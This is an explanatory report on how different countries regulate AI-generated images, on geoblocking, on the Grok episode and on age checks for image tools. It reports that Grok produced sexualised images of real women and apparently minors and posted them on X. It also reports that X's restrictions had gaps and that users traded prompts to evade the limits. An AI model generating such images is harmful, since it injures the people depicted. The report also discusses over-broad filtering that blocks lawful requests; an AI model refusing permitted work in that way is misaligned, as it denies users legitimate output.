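Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code sets a prison sentence of three to fifteen years for defaming, insulting or threatening the king, the queen, the heir or the regent. In 2023, a Bangkok court sentenced a man to two years for selling calendars with cartoon ducks that the court found mocked the king. A filter that looked for the king's face would not have blocked those cartoons.

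A picture its maker never shows anyone is unlikely to count as an insult in law, but sending it to one person may be enough. Thailand's Computer Crime Act can also make a service provider liable if it knowingly goes along with a user's offence, so hosts have good reason to remove doubtful images quickly.

Section 299 of India's 2023 criminal code punishes deliberate and malicious insults to a religion that are intended to outrage its followers. The offence includes visible representations and carries up to three years in prison. Because it depends on the maker's intention, the same drawing of a deity could be legal if a devout illustrator made it but criminal if someone made it to start a riot.

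China's 2023 measures put the duty on the AI provider by forbidding public services from generating content that harms the national image, incites separatism or undermines national unity. These categories are much broader than an insult to a named person, so providers have to guess which political pictures officials would object to. Like the EU's vague standard for safeguards, this encourages providers to refuse more requests than the law requires.

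In the United States, the First Amendment protects nearly all images that mock public figures, national symbols or religion. The Supreme Court held in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) that a public figure could not win damages for a crude parody that nobody would take as fact, and in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) that a state could not punish a protester for burning the American flag. German law is stricter. It punishes public contempt for the national flag, and insults to a religion if they could disturb the public peace, but it does not punish people for making such images privately.

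### Banned political symbols

Section 86a of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to distribute or publicly use the symbols of Nazi and other banned organisations, or to make or store them for distribution. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Drawing a swastika in a private notebook is legal, and the law has exceptions for purposes such as art and teaching. In 2007, the Federal Court of Justice also ruled that people may use a crossed-out or smashed swastika if it obviously expresses opposition to Nazism. A filter that only recognises the swastika's shape would block these legal anti-Nazi images too.

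In Britain, section 13 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to publish an image of an article, such as a flag, in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion that the person publishing it supports a banned organisation. The law covers images "produced by any means", including AI-generated ones. A news site could legally publish a picture of a flag that would be illegal for an admirer of the organisation to publish.

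South Korea's National Security Act can apply to an image before anyone shares it. Article 7 punishes people who make, possess or distribute drawings in order to praise or promote an "anti-state" organisation, which in practice usually means North Korea. The Constitutional Court upheld these provisions in 2023. Prosecutors must prove the purpose, so a historian who generates a North Korean poster for a lecture should not be guilty, even though the image may look exactly like one made by a supporter.

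The United States has no comparable ban. American courts protect the display of a swastika unless it is part of an unlawful act, such as a threat against a particular person.

### Can a label replace a ban?

A government that worries about people mistaking AI images for photographs can allow the images and require a label. The EU, China and India do this, while US federal law has no general labelling requirement for AI images.

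In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images in a form that software can read. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026. The mark can be invisible, such as a watermark hidden in the pixels. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), providers must also give people a way to detect the mark. Tools that only do standard editing are exempt, but open-source systems are not.

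Under the EU AI Act, providers must mark AI-generated images even when the user is a private person. Professional users must also visibly label deepfakes, but the Act does not require this of private users, even if they post a deepfake on social media. Providers that fail to mark images risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). A voluntary code of practice recommends several layers of marking, which is sensible because a screenshot usually loses the information stored in the original file.

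China's rules for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025 (in English in AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number. They must also add a visible label where the public is likely to be confused (ocpl, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*). Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms then check the metadata and add one of three notices. The notice says that the image is synthetic if the metadata confirms it, that it may be synthetic if only the user has declared it, or that it is suspected to be synthetic if the platform has only found traces of AI.

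A Chinese provider may supply an image without the visible label if the user asks for one. The provider must first make the user's labelling duties clear in the service agreement, and keep records for at least six months. This helps a designer who needs a clean picture for an advertisement, and it moves responsibility for the visible label from the provider to the user, whom the authorities can trace.

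India's rules apply only to synthetic media that looks real. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, the rules require labels and metadata, and large social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer before publication. By contrast, an official at China's internet regulator explained that detection is not mandatory there, partly to keep costs manageable, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. India's 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10 percent of the content, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI-Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* (2025), but the final rules require only that it be prominent.

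Suppose a user makes a cartoon dragon and a lifelike picture of a real railway station under water. In the EU, both need a hidden mark, but only the station picture needs a visible label, and only if a professional user publishes it. In China, both need metadata, and the station picture probably needs a visible label too. In India, only the station picture needs a label and metadata.

A label can replace a ban only if the problem is deception. A label would stop many people from believing that the station had flooded, but a labelled picture can still be obscene or insult the Thai king. Under Indian law, tools must label permitted synthetic media and must not generate the prohibited kind at all, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission also points out that complying with the labelling duty does not make an image lawful.

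### What would the strictest rule everywhere cost?

The table sorts the countries by the stage at which their law applies. Some appear twice because they have more than one rule.

| Image | Lawful to make and share | Law restricts sharing | Law restricts making or keeping, or puts a duty on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit image of invented adults | US, unless obscene | Japan, if uncensored; India | UK, for certain kinds; India, if realistic; China |
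| Drawn sexual image of a minor | Japan, unless obscene | Germany | UK; US, if obscene |
| Insult to a ruler, religion or nation | US | Thailand, India, Germany | China |
| Banned political symbol | US | Germany; UK, if it suggests support | South Korea, if meant as support |
| Synthetic image without a label | US, under federal law | China and India, where users must declare it; EU, for professional deepfakes | EU, China and India, where tools must mark it |

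A provider could apply the strictest entry in each row to everyone. It would then need only one policy and would not have to work out where each user is. A user in a strict country also could not get a forbidden image by pretending to be somewhere else.

A provider could meet most of the labelling rules that the EU, China and India set for image generators by putting a hidden mark in every image and a visible label on every realistic one. Designers would dislike the visible label, but it wouldn't stop them from getting the images they want.

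Applying one country's ban worldwide can block many images that are legal where they were requested. In an invented example, users worldwide make 1,000 requests for images with Nazi symbols, and 50 of them come from Germany. A German rule applied only in Germany blocks 50 images. Applied everywhere, it blocks all 1,000, including 950 requested where German law doesn't apply. In general, if a country accounts for a share $c$ of the requests for some type of image, a share $1 - c$ of the images blocked by a worldwide rule were requested elsewhere. Some of those requests may come from countries with similar laws, so the share blocked needlessly may be somewhat smaller.

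Even some of the 50 German blocks may be unnecessary, since German law does not punish people for making a picture they keep private. Many of these laws concern publication, so refusing to generate the image enforces them too early. An Indian family that wants a Hindu swastika on a wedding invitation would probably be refused too, if the provider's filter could not distinguish it from the Nazi one.

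Applying national bans worldwide would do the most harm to political images. If a provider applied the Thai and Chinese rules everywhere, an American cartoonist could not use its image generator to mock a king, and a Taiwanese student could not use it to design a poster for independence. The provider would be extending censorship on behalf of two governments that have no authority over the cartoonist.

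Some countries' laws on images conflict, so a provider cannot comply with all of them by following the strictest. India makes it a crime to publish a map of the country that differs from the official one, which shows Arunachal Pradesh as Indian. China requires maps to follow its own official borders, which put most of that state in China. Because no map showing this border can satisfy both laws, a provider with a single worldwide policy would have to refuse to draw it for everyone, including a geography teacher in Brazil.

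## Do providers change their image rules by country, and does it work?

Providers can vary their image rules by country through geoblocking, which switches a feature off for users whose connection or account places them in a given territory. The social network X announced a geoblock on some pictures of real people in January 2026, after its chatbot Grok had made huge numbers of sexualised images of women and children. Testers found gaps in X's new restrictions within two days. Google also has regional limits, mainly on video, and they seem to block a fair amount of harmless material.

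### How the Grok episode unfolded

Grok's developer, then called xAI, has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. People can use Grok through its own app and website or on X, where its account can post pictures publicly. Grok's image generation and editing opened to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026).

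Many X users then asked Grok to put the person in a photograph into a bikini or underwear, or into a provocative pose. Grok usually refused to make nudes but went along with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. It posted the results directly on X. When one woman reported sexualised pictures of herself, X removed some but replied that others broke no guideline, according to *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* by NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation.

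Estimates of the scale differ by a factor of more than 100. Bloomberg reported an analysis that found Grok made as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period in late December. Copyleaks, a company that detects deepfakes, estimated about one non-consensual sexual image a minute at one point around the new year. "Sexualised" is a broader category than "non-consensual sexual", and the two estimates may cover different days, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. Even the Copyleaks rate would come to 1,440 images a day.

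AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined 50,000 prompts and 20,000 images from the week of 25 December to 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing. Most of these people were women, and about 2 percent appeared to be minors, some of them younger than five. The researchers had to judge ages from appearance, and they could not work out the total number of such images from their sample. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a total of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Whether each of those images would meet the legal definition depends on the country, since some laws cover a sexualised picture of a clothed child and others require more.

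X first responded by limiting image editing to paying users, arguing that this would let it hold people accountable for abuse. Payments do usually reveal who someone is, but subscribers could still make the same images, and Virginia's attorney general now argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable". Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later.

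### An editing block and a geoblock

On 14 January, X announced two more measures. Kapoor (2026) quotes both in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Some news reports treated them as one measure, but they cover different things.

The editing block applied worldwide. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that the block also applied to paying users.

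X said it had geoblocked Grok's ability to generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Users elsewhere could still make them.

X did not explain why it treated edits more strictly. One plausible reason is that a user can edit a photograph of anyone, including a neighbour or classmate, while a written prompt mostly produces likenesses of people famous enough to appear often in the training data.

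X also did not name the jurisdictions, so a user or regulator could not tell whether the geoblock had failed to stop a picture or X had never meant to block it. Few countries ban pictures of adults in bikinis as such, and even the new EU ban does not cover most pictures of people in underwear. If X applied its own wording literally, the geoblock may have stopped very little.

### What did testers find?

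The Associated Press tried Grok on 15 January, the morning after the announcement, and found the editing tool still open to free users through X's "Edit image" button and on the separate Grok website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). The tool also produced pictures of people in bikinis for a free account based in California. A day later, NCOSE found that users in the United States could still strip people in images down to a bikini in both the standalone app and the X app.

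NCOSE's result inside the X app is the most damaging for X, because the editing block was supposed to apply there, in every country. X could answer that it had promised only to restrict "the Grok account", and that its edit button and the standalone app were separate tools. That may be true, but restricting only the account would not protect a woman whose photograph is altered with one of the other tools.

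Neither organisation reported a test from a country where X considered the images illegal, so we can learn little about the geoblock itself from their results. They found gaps because X had restricted some ways to reach its image model and left others open, not because it had misjudged where users were.

Later evidence comes mostly from X's opponents. In February, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said xAI still let paying subscribers make some sexualised content, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Virginia alleges that users could still make non-consensual images through the standalone app and website, and that the companies were slow to act when people openly traded prompts that got around the limits. SpaceXSI replies that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, closes accounts and notifies the police.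 It has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users.

A more neutral test is an audit of X and Grok by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ofcom announced the audit for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Ofcom's most recent update on the case, from October, does not include the results.

### Where do the investigations stand?

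Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, and Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, the step at which it would formally accuse X of breaking the law. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, such as intimate image abuse, and has set aside the duties that protect children from pornography. Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom considers the problem unrelated to the reports about Grok. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to block a site in Britain. The UK's data protection regulator has also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in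 deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The Online Safety Act treats an AI picture that a user shares on a social network like any other post. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act exempts a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. So Ofcom is investigating how X handled Grok's pictures, but not the standalone app, where testers found the most obvious gap.

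The EU case also concerns X as a platform. The Commission opened it on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The fine could reach 6 percent of annual revenue. The case still had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December.

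Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of the three annual risk reports it has filed under the Digital Services Act, and that in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to assess it. If the Commission agrees, large platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in image generator out of their reports. Vergnolle also doubts that Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. The Grok case supports her on enforcement, but the Act applies to platforms and search engines, so it would not have covered a nudifier that runs as a separate app.

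California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a letter ordering it to stop creating and distributing the images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In February he was still asking xAI to confirm that it had stopped. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* listed the case as open in April, with the letter as its last formal step.

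Virginia and Oregon went to court on 23 November under consumer protection law, so their cases depend partly on what the companies told the public. Virginia argues that X made false or misleading claims in January about its new restrictions, and it wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. It also cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. SpaceXSI calls sexual content involving minors abhorrent and says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok. Separately, xAI is suing Minnesota over the state's law against nudification technology.

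Elsewhere, France widened an existing investigation of X to include deepfakes, and India ordered X to review Grok's technology and report back.

### How does geoblocking work?

A provider cannot see where a user is, so it has to infer the country from indirect signals.

| Signal | How it points to a country | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Databases link blocks of internet addresses to places | Some services and company networks make a user appear to be elsewhere, and the databases contain errors |
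| Account country | The user states it at sign-up | People move, and some give a false answer |
| Payment | A card or billing address belongs to a country | Free users have no card on file, and people keep foreign cards after moving |
| App-store region | The store offers an app only in some countries | The website may still work, and travellers keep their home region |

The signals also measure different things. When a German student spends a term in Texas, the network address points to Texas, but the account, card and app store may still point to Germany. A provider that wants to follow the law of the user's current location should rely on the network address, which is also one of the easier signals to change.

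Providers can combine signals, but they then have to decide what to do when two of them disagree. In an invented example, a tool has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are in a country that bans some type of image. The network address misses 10 percent of the users in that country and wrongly places 2 percent of the others there. The account country misses 5 percent and wrongly includes 1 percent. If the two kinds of error are independent, the results are:

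| Block a user if | Users in the country blocked, of 100 | Users elsewhere blocked, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal points to the country | 99.5 | 27 |
| Both signals point to the country | 85.5 | 0.2 |

Blocking on either signal makes sense for serious abuse, and requiring both makes sense for something like a flag that is legal nearly everywhere. The 99.5 figure is too optimistic because someone who hides their network address to get a forbidden image will probably give a false account country too. The errors are therefore not independent for the users the provider most wants to stop. Geoblocking works best on people who are not trying to get around it, but it still has some value because many people who would make a fake picture if it were easy would not bother to evade a block.

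### Google's regional limits

Google's clearest regional limits on showing people concern video. Developers can request clips from its video generator, Veo, with a few lines of code, as Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* shows. One setting determines whether a clip may show people, and of what age. A reply to matstops in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes the regional rules from Google's documentation. In the EU, the UK, Switzerland, and the Middle East and North Africa, developers using Veo 3 and 3.1 can only choose the option that allows adults but not children. The older Veo 2 shows no people by default in these regions, but developers can change the setting to allow adults.

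A second limit applies to users' own footage. Google's help page for Flow, its filmmaking tool, says that editing uploaded videos is unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the UK and some unnamed US states. The restriction applies whether or not the video shows a person. Agentpedia's *Why Gemini Omni Flash Refuses Your Clips*, a blog guide to another Google video model, describes a similar regional restriction. It separately lists a rule against turning a still photograph and a sound recording into a video of a person talking, which suggests that Google prohibits this kind of deepfake regardless of region.

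Google switches off a feature or a setting for a whole region. This is much easier to enforce than X's geoblock, which X tied to what is illegal in each place, so someone has to decide what the local law says and whether the picture shows a real person in revealing clothes. A developer can also look up Google's rule in advance.

The drawback is that Google blocks far more than the law requires. In Spain, for example, it blocks a video of an invented family having breakfast, which is legal there. The regions on the list have very different laws, so Google is probably leaving itself a wide safety margin rather than applying any particular statute.

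Enforcement can be even cruder, blocking images that contain no people. In *Blocked images although they contain no human*, a 2025 forum thread, Basauri complained that a Google tool would not animate a headless bronze lion or a wig, with an error message that people were not permitted "in your country". A reply explained that the tool detects the country automatically and, in the same four regions, blocks pictures with human-like features even if they show no real person. Flagging a headless lion is a classifier error, but users outside these regions would not have run into it because the rule did not apply there.

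Google's documentation may also differ from what users get. In *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* (2026), a developer in Sweden reported that since 22 July Veo had rejected the adults-only value, the only one the documentation allows there. This is a single report, and the restriction could apply to that developer's account rather than to Sweden. If other European accounts have the same problem, Google's actual rule for them is stricter than its published one.

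### Is it enough to follow local law?

If a provider applies each country's image rules only in that country, an American cartoonist doesn't have to follow Thailand's rules about its king. This also leaves each country's limits to its own people, who can vote to change them, at least in a democracy. These are good reasons to geoblock political and religious images, because laws on those images mostly protect the public in one country. If nobody in Thailand can make or see a banned cartoon, the Thai law has largely achieved its aim.

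Sexual images of real people harm the person shown, who may live in a different country from the user, so a geoblock in that person's country cannot stop all of them. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to generate undressed images of British residents, 700 from Britain and 300 from elsewhere. A British geoblock that locates every user correctly would still miss the 300. The provider usually cannot base the block on where the person shown lives instead, because it cannot tell that from a photograph.

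National regulators can deal with part of this. Ofcom describes its job as judging whether sites protect people in the UK from content that is illegal there, so it can hold X responsible when British users see an illegal picture made in Texas. But if the picture circulates only among people in Texas, perhaps including the British woman's colleagues at an American office, Ofcom can do little for her.

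For this reason NCOSE wants providers to ban sexualised deepfakes regardless of local law. Its case is strong for edits to photographs of real people, and X conceded much of it by applying its editing block worldwide. A worldwide rule need not impose one country's politics on others, since hardly any government claims that its citizens have a legitimate need to make fake nude images of strangers.

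The difficulty is how to write the rule. X's editing block depends on clothing, so it would also stop a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organisations led by European Digital Rights (EDRi) make a related argument that the EU ban focuses too much on body parts and on whether the person is identifiable, when the real issue for adults is consent. They also fear that it will push providers to filter lawful sexual expression and health information. A worldwide rule based on consent would not block the swimsuit shopper, but providers would need a way to confirm that she is the person in the photograph.

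EDRi and its partners raise another problem with laws that stop at a border. A company based in the EU can still develop an AI system that it may not sell there and export it. Their point is about prohibited AI in general, but it applies to nudifiers too, because the ban covers offering them in the EU but not building them there. A firm in Lyon could apparently develop an undressing app, geoblock the EU to help it comply with the ban, and sell the app in countries with weaker laws. Its customers abroad could still upload photographs of people in Lyon.

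This is a good reason not to treat a geoblock as proof that a company is behaving responsibly. It is a weaker reason to apply EU law to every AI product a European company sells abroad, since some bans reflect local choices that other countries may reasonably reject. The case for an export ban is much stronger for tools designed to abuse real people. Britain's new offences already come close to such a ban because they cover making a nudification tool as well as supplying one, so a developer in Manchester could probably commit a crime without having any British customers.

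## How does a user's age change what an image tool will make?

OpenAI and Google restrict sexually explicit images even for adults, so their age limits mostly affect subjects like gore and self-harm. Grok lets adults make more, and testers have found its age checks weak.

### What can adults and teenagers make?

OpenAI's written rules allow adults more than its products do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit non-consensual intimate content and exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, but contain no general ban on sexual content for adults.

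In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would include erotica for age-verified users. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults" but didn't explain how far the erotica would go, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. OpenAI delayed the mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026)). The mode still had no launch date in September, and the existing limits on erotic content remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

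OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Since August, OpenAI has placed people in it if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version has extra safeguards against explicit sexual and graphic content. It also warns teenagers about uploading private or sensitive pictures, which is useful in an image editor because uploading a picture can itself be risky.

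OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists gore, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme beauty standards among the material the company limits for teenagers. ChatGPT might therefore refuse to draw a bloody battle scene for a fifteen-year-old but draw it for an adult. OpenAI's published test results for Images 2.5 don't separate teenagers from adults, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the difference is for images.

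OpenAI's video generator Sora, which the company closed in March 2026, applied its filters more strictly to users who might be under 18 and blocked them from making some categories of video, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*. In ChatGPT, parents can switch off image generation and editing on a linked teenager's account, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains. This blocks harmless images too, but it doesn't depend on a classifier judging each picture correctly.

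If OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the teen limits. An adult with a new account may therefore face them until OpenAI learns more about them or they prove their age.

Grok's developer, SpaceXSI, sets a minimum age of 13 and requires a parent's permission up to age 17 (*Terms of Service*, 2026). It warns that some features and prompts may lead to sexual situations or violence. The company promises safeguards for minors "as required by applicable law", which commits it to little where no such law exists.

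SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans undressing real people and sexualising children, but has no separate rules for teenagers and no general ban on explicit images of invented adults. Since July 2025, Grok's image generator has had a "spicy" mode that removes adult-content protections, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*.

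In its *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026), the campaign group Common Sense Media tested Grok with teen accounts, rated its overall risk "unacceptable" and found that it had few ways to identify teenagers. A parents' guide from the phone company Vodafone describes automatic filters for under-18s and a stricter Kids Mode that parents can lock with a PIN. The automatic filters won't protect a fourteen-year-old whom Grok classifies as an adult. Where SpaceXSI allows it, people can also use Grok without logging in, so the company has no account from which to learn their age.

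Google bans sexually explicit images for adults too, but some smaller services allow more. Civitai, a site where people share image models and generate pictures, has allowed explicit images of invented adults. On a site like that, users can make pornography only if they pass the age check.

### How does a provider find out a user's age?

The simplest age check is self-declaration, in which the user enters a date of birth or ticks a box. A twelve-year-old can pass by lying, but a stated age under 18 is still useful because few adults would claim to be fourteen to get a more restricted tool. OpenAI accepts a stated age under 18 but still checks people who say they are older. SpaceXSI's terms let it import a date of birth from a user's X profile, though the imported date is no more reliable than the one on the profile.

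In a document check, the user photographs an identity document. Software checks that it looks genuine and reads the date of birth. The user then takes a live selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on the document so that a teenager can't use a parent's passport. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for these checks. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the document and selfie within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

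A face-based age estimate needs only a selfie. The software first checks that the selfie shows a live person, since a child could otherwise hold up a picture of an adult. A model trained on faces of known age then estimates the user's age, and the provider compares the estimate with a cut-off. This is more private than a document check because it doesn't require the user's name, but the user still has to send a picture of their face.

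OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the model predicts that an adult account may belong to a minor, OpenAI moves the account to the teen version and invites the user to verify their age. Most users don't have to do anything, but OpenAI has to analyse how they use the service. The model might also mistake some adults for minors, such as a teacher who spends every afternoon on school algebra.

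When a tool mistakes a teenager for an adult, the error is harder to correct than the reverse, because the teenager may be happy with the adult version and have no reason to complain. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that linked parents receive a notice before teen protections end. If the notice is wrong, parents cannot verify the teenager's age themselves and have to persuade the teenager to do it.

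An image app can also get a user's age range from the phone or app store. A parent enters a child's age when setting up the device, and the operating system gives apps that request it a range, such as 13 to 15. Apple offers this to app developers, and a California law passed in 2025 requires operating systems to provide similar information from 2027. The image company doesn't need a document or a selfie, but the age range is wrong if a child uses a parent's tablet and may be missing if the child opens the tool in a web browser.

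### How accurate are face-based estimates?

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph of a face, using about 11.5 million photographs from government records. On visa photographs, the best program's average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years for the best one in NIST's 2014 test. Errors were nearly always larger for women's faces than for men's.

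People just over the legal age limit are the hardest for age checks to classify, which an average over all ages doesn't show. Australia's government commissioned a trial of age checks before it barred under-16s from social media. In the 2025 results, face-based checks for a minimum age of 16 wrongly rejected about 8.5 percent of 16-year-olds and 2.6 percent of 17-year-olds. A check for age 18 will probably make most of its wrongful rejections among people aged 18 to 20.

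Providers can reduce the number of minors who pass by setting the cut-off above the legal age. To see the effect, suppose that an estimator's errors follow a normal distribution and average out to zero. If the true age is $a$ and the cut-off is $t$, the chance of passing is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t-a}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. An average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 3.9 years, which gives these results:

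| True age | Passes with a cut-off of 18 | Passes with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

With a cut-off of 18, this estimator would let through two in five 17-year-olds. A cut-off of 25 would stop nearly all of them, but it would also send nine in ten 20-year-olds to another check. Newer estimators are probably better, and real errors don't follow such a neat curve. But if an estimator's errors are several years, a provider must choose between admitting many older teenagers and inconveniencing many young adults.

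### What does a stricter setting cost?

In a hypothetical example, an image tool has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors. Its age check passes 5 percent of minors and rejects 8 percent of adults, so 5 minors get through and 72 adults must prove their age another way. The provider considers a stricter setting that would pass 1 percent of minors but reject 25 percent of adults.

| Invented example | Original setting | Stricter setting |
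|---|---|---|
| Minors who pass, of 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Adults who must prove their age, of 900 | 72 | 225 |
| Share of rejected users who are adults | 72 / 167 = 43% | 225 / 324 = 69% |

The stricter setting stops 4 more minors and sends 153 more adults to a second check, or about 38 for each extra minor stopped. That may be reasonable for a pornography generator, but it is hard to justify for a tool whose adult setting only adds some blood to battle scenes.

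The document check matters at least as much as the first check. Suppose all the rejected minors try it and 10 percent pass, perhaps with an older brother's passport. Under the original setting, 9 or 10 of the 95 rejected minors get in this way, about twice as many as passed the first check. In total, about 15 minors get in under the original setting and 11 under the stricter one. The provider would do better to fix the document check before adopting the stricter setting, which would inconvenience another 153 adults.

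Some rejected adults will also have no suitable document or refuse to show one. If one in ten does, the tool shuts out about 7 adults under the original setting and 22 or 23 under the stricter one.

### Which age-check laws reach image generators?

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that provide pornography, including tools that generate pornographic images, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from normally encountering it. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for not having age checks. The duty can therefore apply to a generator even if it has no public gallery.

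Ofcom judges an age check by whether it is technically accurate, robust against tricks, reliable and fair. Matching an identity document to a selfie, estimating age from a face and checking a credit card can all qualify, but asking users to declare their own age can't. Predicting age from account behaviour isn't among Ofcom's examples, though the list isn't exhaustive. Ofcom sets no maximum error rate, so the figures in the invented example don't by themselves determine whether that check passes. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025, saying it couldn't afford to comply with the Act.

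In the United States, the main age-check laws are state laws. A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is sexual material harmful to minors. This roughly means material that is obscene for minors, even if adults have a right to see it. Sites can check age with government-issued identification or transaction records, for example. More than 20 other states have passed similar laws.

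The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. The justices disagreed mainly over how strictly courts should review a law that burdens adults' access to lawful speech. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

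The ruling makes similar state laws much easier to defend, but it leaves open how the one-third test applies to an image generator, whose pictures don't exist until users request them. A gallery of finished pictures would be much easier to measure. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that adult uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. A state could use that figure against SpaceXSI. The company could reply that traffic isn't the same as material on a website, and that many adult uses may be text or too mild to count.

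A California law in force since January 2026 directly regulates image generation by "companion chatbots", which are systems capable of meeting a user's social needs. An operator that knows a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. This requirement may not apply if the operator never learns the user's age.

Australia's industry codes cover generative AI as well as pornography sites and social media. The codes that took effect in March 2026 require age assurance for chatbots and other AI services that pose a high enough risk of giving children sexually explicit material. Companies that ignore an order to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The British duty is the clearest of the three countries' rules for a pornography generator. The Australian codes may matter more to general assistants, because their requirements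 depend on the service's risk rather than on how much of its content is pornographic.

### Is the protection worth the loss of privacy?

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute and argues that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent, talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert to the parent.

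These tests were mostly about text, and some safeguards worked, so they don't show how often the teen version makes unsuitable pictures. They do show a limit of age checks, since the tester was using a teen account and a more accurate age estimate would not have helped. An image tool can correctly identify a user as fifteen and still show gore if its filter misses the picture.

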